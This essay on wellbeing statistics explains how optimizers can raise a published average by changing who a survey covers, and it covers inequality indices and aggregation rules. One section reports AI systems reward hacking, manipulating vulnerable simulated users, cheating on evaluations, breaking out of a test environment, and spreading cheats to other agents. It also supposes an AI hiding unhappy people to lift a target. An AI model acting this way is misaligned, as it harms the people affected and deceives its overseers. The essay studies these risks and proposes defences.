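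A plain headcount is also defensible as a description of how many people are doing badly, especially if nobody's budget depends on it. Even then, it is better to publish the share of people below each possible cutoff up to 5. If a policy takes a point from the person at 1 to lift someone from 4 to 5, the share below 5 falls from 100% to 75%, but the loss shows up in the share below 1, which rises from zero to 25%.

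These shares can sometimes show whether things have improved without any assumption about the size of the steps between scores. As Foster and colleagues explain, if the share below every cutoff in a range is lower than before, the gap and the squared gap must also be lower for any threshold in that range. The UK's quarterly sample of 20,000 is large enough to provide the figures. Even if only 0.2% of adults scored 0, about 40 respondents would do so, which is enough to meet ONS's publication rules.

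If the shares move in different directions, someone still has to decide how much the gains and losses matter. Helping the two people at 4 reduces the number of people below 5, while helping the person at 1 reduces the number below 2. Choosing whom to help requires a judgement about the distances on the scale, or about who should have priority.

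## What an optimizer would do with these gaps

The gaps in a wellbeing figure matter more once someone tries to raise the figure. An optimizer is any agent, human or machine, that picks actions by their effect on a measured figure. Examples include a minister who has promised a higher average and a program that ranks policies by their predicted averages. Both can raise the figure by improving people's lives or by changing whose lives the survey covers.

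### The published mean as a target

Let $f_i$ be 1 if person $i$ lives in the country and is on the sampling frame, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_i$ be the probability that they answer if selected, and $x_i$ the score they give. Without weights, the mean from a large survey is close to

$$\hat M = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,p_i\,x_i}{\sum_i f_i\,p_i}.$$

An action can raise this through any of the three terms. If $R$ is the denominator, then for a person on the frame

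- raising their score by one point adds $p_i/R$,
- lowering their probability of answering by a small amount $\delta$ adds about $\delta(\hat M - x_i)/R$,
- taking them off the frame adds $p_i(\hat M - x_i)/(R - p_i)$.

An optimizer gains the same amount from raising someone's satisfaction by a point however satisfied they already are, but it gains more from losing someone from the sampling frame the worse their life is going. It gains nothing by helping people who are already outside the frame and loses nothing by harming them.

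The table compares some actions in the example population, assuming that everyone starts on the frame and would answer.

| Action | Change in published mean | Change in true mean of the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ten low scorers from 3 to 4 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Move five of them to a hostel outside the frame | +0.24 | 0 |
| The same, but their scores fall to 2 | +0.24 | −0.05 |
| Make all ten half as likely to answer | +0.24 | 0 |
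| Interview 20 more people by telephone, if that adds half a point to their answers | +0.10 | 0 |
| Policy X (90 people gain 0.4 points, ten lose 1) | +0.26 | +0.26 |

Losing five low scorers raises the figure more than adding a point to each of the ten would. Each of the ten would have to gain nearly 2.4 points to match it. The gap is wider for the headcount, which falls by nearly half when five are lost but doesn't change when all ten rise to 4. Survey weights would undo some of this, but only if the statisticians' weighting cells separate the lost people from more satisfied ones.

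An optimizer can exploit these gaps without anyone intending harm. Suppose a government uses a program trained on past surveys to find the housing policy with the highest predicted life satisfaction. Cities that house homeless people in hostels have slightly higher averages than cities that give them flats, because the survey leaves out people in hostels. The program therefore recommends hostels. It may contain no information about sampling frames, since it only has to compare policies by their effect on the average.

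### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. People often shorten it to the claim that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. Each has a counterpart in wellbeing statistics.

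**Regressional** effects come from noise. Choosing the highest measured value also selects for errors that happen to be positive, especially in small groups. Suppose 20 districts all have a true average of 7.5, and a survey questions 100 people in each. With a standard deviation of 1.7, the highest measured average will be about 7.8. A government that copies that district's policies everywhere will gain nothing, because the district's lead is only sampling error.

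**Extremal** effects appear when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between a statistic and what it measures. The UK's household survey leaves out a small and fairly steady share of people, so its mean normally follows the true one. That is little evidence that the two would match in a country that has moved a twentieth of its adults into institutions. Likewise, if nearly everyone in a country answers 10, it is more likely that respondents are frightened than that their lives are perfect.

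In the **causal** variant, an action changes the measure without changing the goal. For example, switching respondents from web to telephone would raise reported wellbeing if people give more cheerful answers to an interviewer.

Adversarial effects arise when other agents with their own goals respond to the measure. If a council's funding depended on England's adult social care survey, the care workers who help a quarter of respondents complete it would have a reason to encourage more positive answers.

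Policy X fits none of the four, because it raises the true mean. If the policy is wrong, the mistake is choosing the mean as the goal.

The damage from optimizing a measure depends on how large its errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, then among the highest scores on the measure, higher scores tend to go with worse results.

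Life satisfaction has a maximum of 10, so the errors can't be huge, but real improvements are small too. The UK averages in earlier sections range from about 7.3 to 7.7. If the 5% of adults who score below 5 average 3, the reported average would rise by 0.24 if a survey lost all of them, which is more than half of that range.

### Schools that changed who took the test

Florida introduced a new school test in 1996–97 and used the results to identify low-performing schools. The scores of pupils in most disability categories didn't count, so a school could raise its average by reclassifying weak pupils as disabled. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, looked for this in 4.3 million pupil-years of records from six large counties, covering 1991–92 to 1998–99.

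The share of pupils in exempt categories rose from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% in the year before the test and 10.8% three years later. By following individual pupils over time, Figlio and Getzler estimated that the test raised the share by 5.6 percentage points. This is more than the entire rise over those eight years, so it is probably too high. When they controlled for a general time trend, the estimate fell to about 1 point for better-off pupils but was still about 5 points for pupils poor enough to get free school lunches.

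The timing of the change is better evidence than its size, because fourth grade was the first year in which the results had consequences for schools. Among poor pupils who were not in an exempt category in third grade, the share who entered one by fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. The share did not change significantly at the other grades examined, or among better-off pupils. Schools with many poor pupils reclassified more children than other schools, especially those with low maths scores the year before.

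Figlio and Getzler also describe a study by Cullen and Reback (2002), which used the sharp cutoffs in Texas's rewards for schools and found that schools there shaped the pool of test-takers too. Deming and colleagues (2016) write in an article on the Texas system that schools can also shape the pool by encouraging weak pupils to drop out.

Reclassification doesn't always harm the pupil. Special education costs nearly twice as much per child as ordinary schooling, and some of these children may have needed it. But the school's average became less accurate whether or not they needed it.

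### Surgeons who turned to healthier patients

Hospitals provide stronger evidence of harm. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate among heart bypass patients, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. But these patients had also become healthier before their operations, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year. Anyone looking only at deaths among these patients would have called the report cards a success.

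Dranove and colleagues therefore also examined 1.77 million people admitted with heart attacks, whom hospitals can't easily turn away. In this group, mortality did not fall. Bypass operations became more common only among the healthier patients, while the sicker ones became less likely to get angioplasty, the main alternative. Readmissions for heart failure among the sicker patients rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate also rose in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

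Both states adjusted the published death rates for how ill the patients were, much as statisticians weight a survey. But the adjustment could use only recorded characteristics, and a surgeon examining a patient can see more. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

The study covers at most the first four years, and report cards may improve surgery in the long run. Report cards also seem to have led to more of the sickest patients being treated at teaching hospitals, which is probably a benefit.

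### Learning systems that select or target people

Machines can find such strategies without anyone suggesting them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated news recommender that scored well if it correctly predicted what users would click. It could raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away the users who were hard to predict.

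In the simulation, users left or stayed according to how much they liked the top article, so some change in the audience was built in. One training method ran 20 recommenders at once and regularly replaced the least accurate with altered copies of the most accurate. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, but they also changed the audience faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, they caused more change than equally accurate ones trained the ordinary way. Both methods had the same target, so the choice of algorithm alone made the selection of users worse.

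In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, the model played a therapist, and some simulated users gave it good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration.

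This is a different danger from losing low scorers. The vulnerable users raised the average because they gave high ratings to advice that harmed them. A system that talks to people and aims to raise their life satisfaction scores could similarly raise the scores of people it harms.

### How often current agents exploit flawed scoring

Both experiments used systems much weaker than today's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) expected no adversarial effects in its results because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Four years later, researchers routinely measure how often AI agents engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task.

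The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security startup Gray Swan, tests 20 models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). In July 2026, according to the same report, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to an evaluation.

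Models seem more likely to try to cheat when a task is hard. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Raising a country's life satisfaction honestly is also very hard, so an optimizer might exploit gaps in the statistics instead.

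Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that explicit instructions and warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models on cybersecurity tasks.

### What remains an extrapolation

None of these systems had a population statistic as its target. The claim that an AI system would hide unhappy people to raise a wellbeing figure is therefore based on evidence about humans who did something similar and machines that cheat on other tasks.

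An AI system might not need trial and error to exploit the gaps in the UK's wellbeing survey. ONS publishes its methods, including which people it leaves out, and a language model can read them and work out how. The system could hardly learn this by trial and error, because the survey's figure comes out four times a year and contains sampling error, whereas a coding agent can learn from thousands of quick results during training.

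### Would existing checks be enough?

Governments watch several indicators, independent statisticians run the surveys, and people have to approve policies. All three checks help limit the danger, but to different degrees.

Additional indicators help least if they come from the same survey, because the mean, the standard deviation, the headcount and the squared gap all improve when the survey no longer covers low scorers. A count of hostel residents from another source would be much more useful, since it would rise if those people moved into hostels.

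Independence is worth more. To raise the UK mean by 0.02, about its quarterly margin of error, by moving people who score 3 out of the frame, a government would have to move roughly 240,000 adults. That is 17 times the number of people in hostels and shelters for the homeless in England and Wales, and somebody would notice. (It would also cut the headcount from 5.0% to 4.6%, a change larger than the sampling error.)

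Changing who answers is far easier. If low scorers average 3 and a fifth of them respond now, the mean rises by the same 0.02 when their response rate drops to about 18%. Making fewer repeat visits to hard-to-reach people might be enough. But ONS decides how many visits to make, so a government's optimizer can't use this method unless it controls the survey or its budget. An optimizer working for a local service that surveys its own clients could use it.

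A human veto works well against obviously bad plans. Few officials would approve a proposal to make unhappy people harder to interview, but a plan to build a hostel sounds kind and often is. An official who sees only that plan and a forecast of higher satisfaction has little reason to object.

Rejecting a bad plan also may not stop similar ones when several AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

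### Defences in measurement

Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some distortion unavoidable whenever people use a metric, so the aim is to keep people from benefiting from the worst kinds.

The most direct defence is a fixed cohort. The government lists everyone at the start and judges a policy by the later scores of those same people, wherever they live. Moving five low scorers to a hostel then leaves the mean at 7.5, and if their scores fall to 2, it drops to 7.45. Dranove and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to hospitals by reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. California and Wisconsin did report by illness, and the study found no robust sign there of a shift towards healthier patients. This is weak support, because those report cards used less detailed data and may have had little influence on doctors.

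A cohort needs a rule for people who can't be found, as it does for people who have died. Carrying forward their old scores removes any gain from losing them but hides later declines in their wellbeing. Counting them as 0 gives an optimizer a strong reason to find them, but also to pester people who have refused. It also means the result is no longer a valid estimate of average satisfaction. The cohort must also take in new residents regularly, or their wellbeing will never count.

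Including everyone doesn't stop gaming if targets apply to separate groups. The No Child Left Behind Act required schools to count disabled pupils and set targets for them as a group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would respond by classifying able children with mild dyslexia as disabled, to raise the group's results.

A frame audit checks whether the survey still covers the same share of the population. Each year, auditors would count the people in hostels, prisons, care homes and temporary accommodation, and interview a random sample of them. They would do the same for people who didn't respond. If average satisfaction rose while the number of people outside the frame also rose, the increase would be suspicious even before anyone knew the excluded people's scores.

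The optimizer should also have no influence over the frame, the interview method or the number of repeat visits, and no access to the list of respondents. An optimizer that knew who the UK's roughly 90,000 respondents were could add a point to the reported national mean by helping only them. A fixed cohort makes this worse, because the same people answer every year. Statisticians would need to keep the list secret and compare the cohort with a fresh sample from time to time.

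Developers can also try to prevent a learning system from being rewarded for changing its population. Krueger and colleagues tested this by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of any change one learner made would go to another. The method worked in simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Training a system on audit results is risky. Williams and colleagues used other language models to filter out manipulative conversations during training, and this sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Auditors should therefore keep at least some of their checks out of both the training target and the training data.

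## Measuring inequality of wellbeing on a 0 to 10 scale

An optimizer can raise average life satisfaction at the expense of a minority, so a government might want to publish a measure of inequality next to the average. Under policy X, where 90 people gain 0.4 points and ten lose 1, the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 1.92, which at least shows readers that the gap has widened.

In *Inequality of Subjective Well-Being as a Comprehensive Measure of Inequality*, Goff, Helliwell and Mayraz (2016) argue that the spread of life satisfaction is a better guide to a society's overall inequality than the spread of income. Countries define income differently, and people also differ in health, education, legal rights and free time. A person's life satisfaction should reflect all of these differences, weighted by how much each matters to that person.

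The standard deviation can also rise when nobody becomes worse off, as an earlier section showed. It falls to zero if the 90 drop to 3, which is an example of the levelling-down objection covered in the next section. The scale itself also causes problems.

### The top and bottom of the scale

Incomes have no upper limit, but nobody can score above 10. If the mean is close to 10, there is little room for scores to differ. For a given mean $m$, the standard deviation is largest when everyone scores either 0 or 10. A share $m/10$ of people must then score 10, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

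$$\frac{m}{10}(10-m)^2 + \left(1-\frac{m}{10}\right)m^2 = m(10-m).$$

The largest possible standard deviation at a mean of $m$ is $\sqrt{m(10-m)}$. This is 5 at a mean of 5, about 4.3 at a mean of 7.5 and 3 at a mean of 9. Satisfied countries may have low standard deviations partly because their scores have less room to vary.

One remedy is to divide the standard deviation by its maximum possible value. In *The Relationship Between Subjective Wellbeing and Subjective Wellbeing Inequality*, Grimes, Jenkins and Tranquilli (2022) credit Delhey and Kohler with proposing this in 2011. The example population's normalised standard deviation is 1.5/4.33, or 0.35, and policy X raises it to 0.46.

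Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, show how much difference this can make. Across 201 countries, the average share of children who survive to age five rose from 80% in 1950 to 97% in 2015. The standard deviation between countries fell throughout. The normalised standard deviation stayed about level until nearly 1990, because the standard deviation was falling no faster than the maximum possible at each average survival rate. It then began to fall too.

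Normalising rests on an ethical judgement that Permanyer and colleagues call the maximality principle. Under this principle, inequality is at its maximum, whatever the mean, when no more wellbeing can be moved from a worse-off person to a better-off one. A population with 99 people at 10 and one at 0 is then as unequal as one with 50 at 10 and 50 at 0. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two judges who take bribes in every case are equally corrupt even if one hears fewer cases.

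I find the principle hard to accept near the top of the scale. If 99 people score 10 and one scores 9, the normalised standard deviation is 0.31, almost as high as in the example population, where ten people score 3. Permanyer and colleagues also define a version for comparing populations of the same size. In that version, the population with a single 9 gets the maximum value of 1, because the other 99 people cannot score any higher.

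Normalising the standard deviation by its largest possible value makes little difference when tracking the UK over time, because that maximum varies by only about 5% as the mean moves between 7.3 and 7.7. It matters more when comparing countries with very different means.

### The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation

Researchers have also applied two standard measures of income inequality to life satisfaction. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The Gini coefficient is the average gap in life satisfaction between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the mean. In the example population, the coefficient of variation is 0.20 and the Gini coefficient is 0.06.

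Dividing by the mean makes sense for income, which has a real zero, because inequality shouldn't change when a country switches from pounds to pence. A life satisfaction scale has no real zero, and as Barrington-Leigh points out, a survey could just as well number the answers from 1 to 11. The example population would then have 90 people at 9 and ten at 4. The standard deviation would still be 1.5, but the coefficient of variation would fall to 0.18 and the Gini coefficient to 0.053. For a broad family of Gini-type indices, *Bias analysis of a linear order-statistic inequality index estimator* (2026) gives the general rule that adding $c$ to every value multiplies the index by $\mu/(\mu+c)$, where $\mu$ is the original mean.

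Both measures also fall if the labels stay as they are and everyone gains a point, even though the two groups are still five points apart. A study that used either measure would therefore tend to find less inequality in more satisfied countries, even if the gaps between people were the same everywhere.

Relative measures of inequality, such as the coefficient of variation, can rank populations differently depending on whether the scale measures satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Suppose half of one population scores 2 for satisfaction and half scores 4, while half of another scores 6 and half scores 8. The coefficients of variation are 0.33 and 0.14, so the first population looks more unequal. If dissatisfaction is measured by subtracting every score from 10, the two figures swap and the second population looks more unequal. The standard deviation is 1 for both populations on either scale.

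### Order without distance

The standard deviation avoids these problems only by assuming that the steps between scores are equal. But the life satisfaction scale may be only ordinal, which means that its numbers show the order of the scores but not the distances between them.

If half of a population scores 2 and half scores 5, the standard deviation is 1.5. If half of a second population scores 7 and half scores 9, it is 1.0. Suppose the difference in wellbeing between 8 and 9 is four times as large as the difference between each pair of adjacent lower scores, so that 12 would be a better label for a 9. The order of the answers hasn't changed, but the second population now has a standard deviation of 2.5 and looks more unequal than the first.

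In 2004, Allison and Foster proposed a comparison that gives the same result for any labels in the right order. It applies to two populations with the same median answer $m$. If $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ are the shares of people who score $t$ or less, population A is less spread out than B if

$$F_A(t) \le F_B(t) \text{ for } t < m \quad\text{and}\quad F_A(t) \ge F_B(t) \text{ for } t \ge m,$$

with a difference somewhere. In words, A has its people closer to the median on both sides.

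To apply this to policy X, the scores have to be whole numbers. Suppose that 36 of the 90 satisfied people move from 8 to 9 and the rest stay at 8, which keeps the mean at the original policy's 7.76. The median is 8 before and after. The share scoring 2 or less rises from zero to 10%, the share scoring 8 or less falls from 100% to 64%, and the shares at the other cutoffs don't change. Policy X therefore spreads the scores out, whatever the distances between the steps on the scale.

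This test doesn't always give a clear result. If five of the ten low scorers fall from 3 to 1 and the other five rise to 5, it ranks neither population as more spread out than the other. It also can't compare populations with different medians.

Abul Naga and Yalcin developed an index in 2008 that respects this ordering but can rank any two populations. Jordá, López-Noval and Sarabia, in *Distributional dynamics of life satisfaction in Europe*, give the general formula. In its simplest version, for a scale with $J$ possible answers, it is

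$$I = \frac{\sum_{j<m} F_j + \sum_{j\ge m} (1-F_j)}{(J-1)/2},$$

where $F_j$ is the share of people who choose answer $j$ or a lower one. The numerator equals the average number of steps between a person's answer and the median. On a scale with eleven answers, the denominator is 5. Ten people in the example population are five steps from the median and the rest are at it, so the average is 0.5 steps and the index is 0.10. The whole-number version of policy X raises it to 0.19.

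Relabelling the points on the scale can't change this index, because it depends only on the number of steps. But it counts every step equally, which is close to the assumption of equal distances that the index was meant to avoid. The general version gives some steps more weight than others by raising the shares below the median to one power and the shares above it to another.

The choice of powers also determines what the index measures. Suppose five of the low scorers are at 1 and five at 5, and they all move to 3. The low scorers are now more equal among themselves, but they form a single group far from everyone else, which economists call polarisation. Jordá and colleagues show that some powers make the index fall in this case and others make it rise; the simplest version doesn't change.

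Jordá and colleagues applied the index to Eurobarometer surveys from 1973 to 2014 and found that inequality of life satisfaction in Europe was significantly higher in 2014 than in 1995, mainly because of increases in Ireland and the Mediterranean countries. Earlier work by Veenhoven, which used the standard deviation and ended in 2010, had found a decline since 1973 in every country studied except West Germany and Portugal. The two studies differ in period as well as method, so the index may not explain their different conclusions.

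### Measuring inequality by rank

Cowell and Flachaire went further in 2017 and did without steps altogether. They give each person a status $s_i$, which is the share of the population with the same score or a lower one. The simplest of their indices is

$$I_0 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln s_i.$$

If everyone has the same score, every status is 1 and the index is zero. In the example population, the 90 people have a status of 1 and the ten have a status of 0.1, which gives an index of 0.23. An upward-looking version defines status as the share of people with the same or a higher score, and gives 0.09. The downward-looking version gives a higher index when a population has a long tail of low scores, as this one does.

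These indices have a serious flaw for anyone concerned about people at the bottom. If the ten fall from 3 to 0, both versions stay the same, because nobody's rank has changed. The whole-number version of policy X raises the downward-looking index from 0.23 to 0.47, but only because the 90 are now split between 8 and 9, not because of the loss to the ten.

Real data contain similar cases. Grimes and colleagues report that in one round of the World Values Survey, the United Kingdom and Venezuela had identical values on both versions of the index, but their standard deviations were 1.9 and 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. Across 58 countries in a later round, the upward-looking and downward-looking versions ranked countries quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

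### People who use only 0, 5 and 10

Ordinal measures still assume that someone with a higher score is at least as satisfied as someone with a lower one. Rounding breaks this assumption, because a person who would otherwise choose 3 may round it to 5 and score above a more satisfied person who answers 4.

Barrington-Leigh calls this focal-value rounding and finds that less educated people do it more. If half of each group in the example population rounded to the nearest of 0, 5 and 10, the survey would record 45 people at 10, 45 at 8, five at 5 and five at 3. The standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to 1.8, and half of the low scorers would no longer score below 5.

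Rounding can also reduce the standard deviation. If half of a population is at 3 and half at 7, and everybody rounds to the nearest of 0, 5 and 10, they all answer 5 and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0. If they are at 2 and 8 instead, they answer 0 and 10, and it rises from 3 to 5. Rounding moves nobody by more than two points, and Barrington-Leigh proves that if a share $\lambda$ of people round, the error in the standard deviation is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda}$. If 20% to 40% of people round, this upper limit is 0.9 to 1.3 points.

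To estimate the size of the error, Barrington-Leigh fitted a statistical model to 300,137 answers to Gallup's ladder question, collected in 135 countries between 2020 and 2022. In the model, each person has an underlying level of satisfaction that depends on income, education, gender and chance, and that corresponds to one of the eleven answers. The person either gives that answer or rounds it, with a probability that depends on their education and country. The fitted model can estimate the answers people in each country would have given without rounding.

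Rounding increased the standard deviation in 133 of the 135 countries, by a median of 0.09 points. The increase was largest in Jamaica, at 0.26, and was only 0.005 in the UK. The next table shows how closely the country rankings with and without rounding match, where 1 means they are identical.

| Statistic | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.999 |
| Standard deviation | 0.992 |
| Gap between the averages of the top and bottom fifths | 0.988 |
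| Cowell-Flachaire index, upward-looking | 0.82 |
| Cowell-Flachaire index, downward-looking | 0.74 |
| Share of people who don't give the most common answer | 0.02 |

The standard deviation does well because rounding shifts it in the same direction in almost every country. The ordinal measures do worst, although they are meant to avoid doubtful assumptions about the scale. They depend on the shares of people at or below each answer, and rounding changes those shares most at the answers people use most. The last measure in the table is almost useless for ranking countries because rounding often changes which answer is most common.

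The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinal measures because the model assumes equal steps between answers. Barrington-Leigh acknowledges this and recommends comparing whole distributions instead of looking for a better single number.

Rounding is too rare in a country like the UK to matter much, but it could distort trends in countries where it is common. If better schooling leads fewer people to round, the standard deviation may fall without any change in how satisfied people are.

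### Does unequal wellbeing make people less satisfied?

Some researchers think inequality of wellbeing matters because it may lower everyone's satisfaction, for example through resentment, sympathy or a loss of trust. Goff and colleagues looked for this link in four large surveys that together cover more than 160 countries. People were less satisfied in places where satisfaction had a higher standard deviation, even after adjustment for GDP per head and personal characteristics such as age and marital status. A standard deviation one point lower was associated with satisfaction about one point higher, roughly the same difference as a tripling of GDP per head. Income inequality was less strongly linked to satisfaction.

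The scale's upper limit could produce this pattern on its own, because a high mean leaves less room for scores to differ. Goff and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

- The link was stronger among people who wanted smaller income differences. A purely mechanical effect should be the same for everyone.
- Trust in other people was lower where the standard deviation was higher, and this hardly changed after adjustment for average satisfaction.
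- They estimated what the answers would look like if satisfaction had a symmetric distribution that continued beyond 10. The link became about a third weaker, so they concluded that at least two-thirds of it was real.

They did not claim to have shown that inequality causes dissatisfaction.

Grimes and colleagues re-examined the link in one of the four surveys, the World Values Survey, with 302,919 respondents. They repeated the original analysis and got nearly the same result, a standardised coefficient of −0.15 compared with −0.17. This means that satisfaction is 0.15 standard deviations lower where inequality is one standard deviation higher. When they compared each country only with itself in other years and removed worldwide trends, the coefficient became 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

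This is good evidence against a large effect of wellbeing inequality on satisfaction, though a small effect is still possible. Countries with unequal wellbeing probably differ from others in lasting ways, such as the quality of their institutions, that also make people less satisfied. Income inequality, however, was associated with lower satisfaction in the stricter analysis.

When Grimes and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with the Cowell-Flachaire indices, more inequality went with lower satisfaction on the upward-looking index and with higher satisfaction on the downward-looking one. They suggest that satisfaction depends on which end of the scale most people are near, because having many dissatisfied neighbours may make life worse and having many satisfied ones may make it better. But they also warn that the result could be simple arithmetic, which I think is more likely. A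 country where most people are near the bottom has many dissatisfied people by definition, so a randomly chosen resident will tend to be dissatisfied whether or not neighbours affect each other.

Barrington-Leigh's work gives some support to each side. Correcting for rounding barely weakens the link between countries' means and standard deviations, so rounding doesn't explain it. But Barrington-Leigh also created artificial data in which inequality had no effect on anyone, less educated people rounded more, and attitudes to inequality varied with education. The link still appeared stronger among people who disliked inequality, so the first of the three tests can give a false positive.

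A government therefore has little reason to expect that a lower standard deviation will make the whole population more satisfied. Fairness and the situation of the people at the bottom are stronger reasons to care about inequality.

### When the people at the bottom are missing

All these measures describe only the people in the data. If five of the ten low scorers in the example population drop out of the survey, every measure in the table falls, and the population seems to have become more equal.

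| Measure | All 100 people | Five low scorers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Standard deviation as a share of its maximum | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Abul Naga-Yalcin index | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cowell-Flachaire index, downward-looking | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Cowell-Flachaire index, upward-looking | 0.09 | 0.05 |

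If all ten dropped out, every measure would be zero.

The standard deviation can also fail to show the harm from policy X if people are missing from the survey. Suppose five of the ten people the policy harms disappear from the survey. The data then contain 90 people at 8.4 and five at 2, with a mean of 8.06 and a standard deviation of 1.43. In these data, average satisfaction has risen from the original 7.5, and inequality has fallen from the original 1.5.

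Leaving a small group out of a survey makes the standard deviation too low if the group's members score more than about one standard deviation from the mean, and slightly too high if they score closer. Suppose the UK survey finds a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7 but misses a further 1% of adults, who would all score 3. Including them would raise the standard deviation by about 0.05, which is ten times Barrington-Leigh's estimate of the effect of rounding in the UK.

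The absence of people at the top has a similar effect. In *Survey Nonresponse and the Distribution of Income*, Korinek, Mistiaen and Ravallion found that richer American households were less likely to answer a large official survey. Correcting for this raised measured income inequality appreciably but changed the poverty rate only slightly. They estimated how income affects the chance of answering by comparing response rates between areas. The same approach might work for life satisfaction if average satisfaction differs enough between areas, but it couldn't detect whether satisfied and dissatisfied people in the same area respond at different rates.

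Reweighting also requires the survey to reach at least some of the people at the top, a limit that *Missing Top Income Recipients* describes for income surveys. Researchers can only give more weight to answers they have. If an income survey includes no very rich people, they can turn to tax records, but there are no equivalent records for life satisfaction.

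## Ethical rules for adding up wellbeing

Suppose a government can afford either policy X, which raises the wellbeing of 90 people from 8 to 8.4 and lowers that of ten others from 3 to 2, or policy Y, which leaves the 90 at 8 and raises the ten to 4.5. An inequality measure can show that policy X widens the gap between the two groups, but not whether it makes things better or worse overall. That judgement requires an aggregation rule, which turns many people's wellbeing levels into one ranking of outcomes.

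Philosophers and economists have argued mostly about four rules. In the formulas, $w_i$ is person $i$'s wellbeing, which for now is the same as their life satisfaction score. Every outcome contains the same 100 people, so problems with changing populations don't arise.

- **Utilitarian:** add up everyone's wellbeing, $\sum_i w_i$, and prefer the larger total.
- **Prioritarian:** add up $\sum_i g(w_i)$, where $g$ rises with wellbeing but more and more slowly. With the square root as $g$, a rise from 3 to 4 adds 0.27 and a rise from 7 to 8 adds 0.18.
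- **Sufficientarian:** choose a threshold $z$ for having enough. One version counts the people below it. Another adds up their shortfalls, $\sum_{w_i<z}(z-w_i)$, and prefers the smaller total.
- **Leximin:** sort each outcome from the lowest level to the highest, $w_{(1)} \le w_{(2)} \le \dots$, and prefer the outcome with the higher level at the first position where the two differ.

| Measure | Baseline | Policy X | Policy Y |
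|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.50 | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| Average square root | 2.719 | 2.750 | 2.758 |
| Share below 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average shortfall below 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule ranks X first. The three outcomes tie on the headcount, and the remaining rules rank Y first. Of these, leximin and the shortfall rule rank X below doing nothing. The square-root rule ranks it above doing nothing, because the 90 small gains outweigh the ten losses even though the losses count for more.

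None of the four rules depends on who is at which level of wellbeing. When people swap levels, the result under each rule stays the same, so it doesn't show the losses of those who moved down. The published distribution doesn't show them either.

### The case for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up as anyone in the population. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage from 1955 according to which the value of that gamble is the arithmetic mean of everyone's utility. Someone with an equal chance of becoming any of the 100 people would expect 7.76 under policy X and 7.65 under policy Y.

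Harsanyi also proved a theorem that needs no imaginary stranger. In its modern form it has four premises:

- The government ranks risky options by the expected value of some score for outcomes.
- An option is better for a person exactly when it gives them higher expected wellbeing.
- If two options are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.
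- It makes no difference which person has which level.

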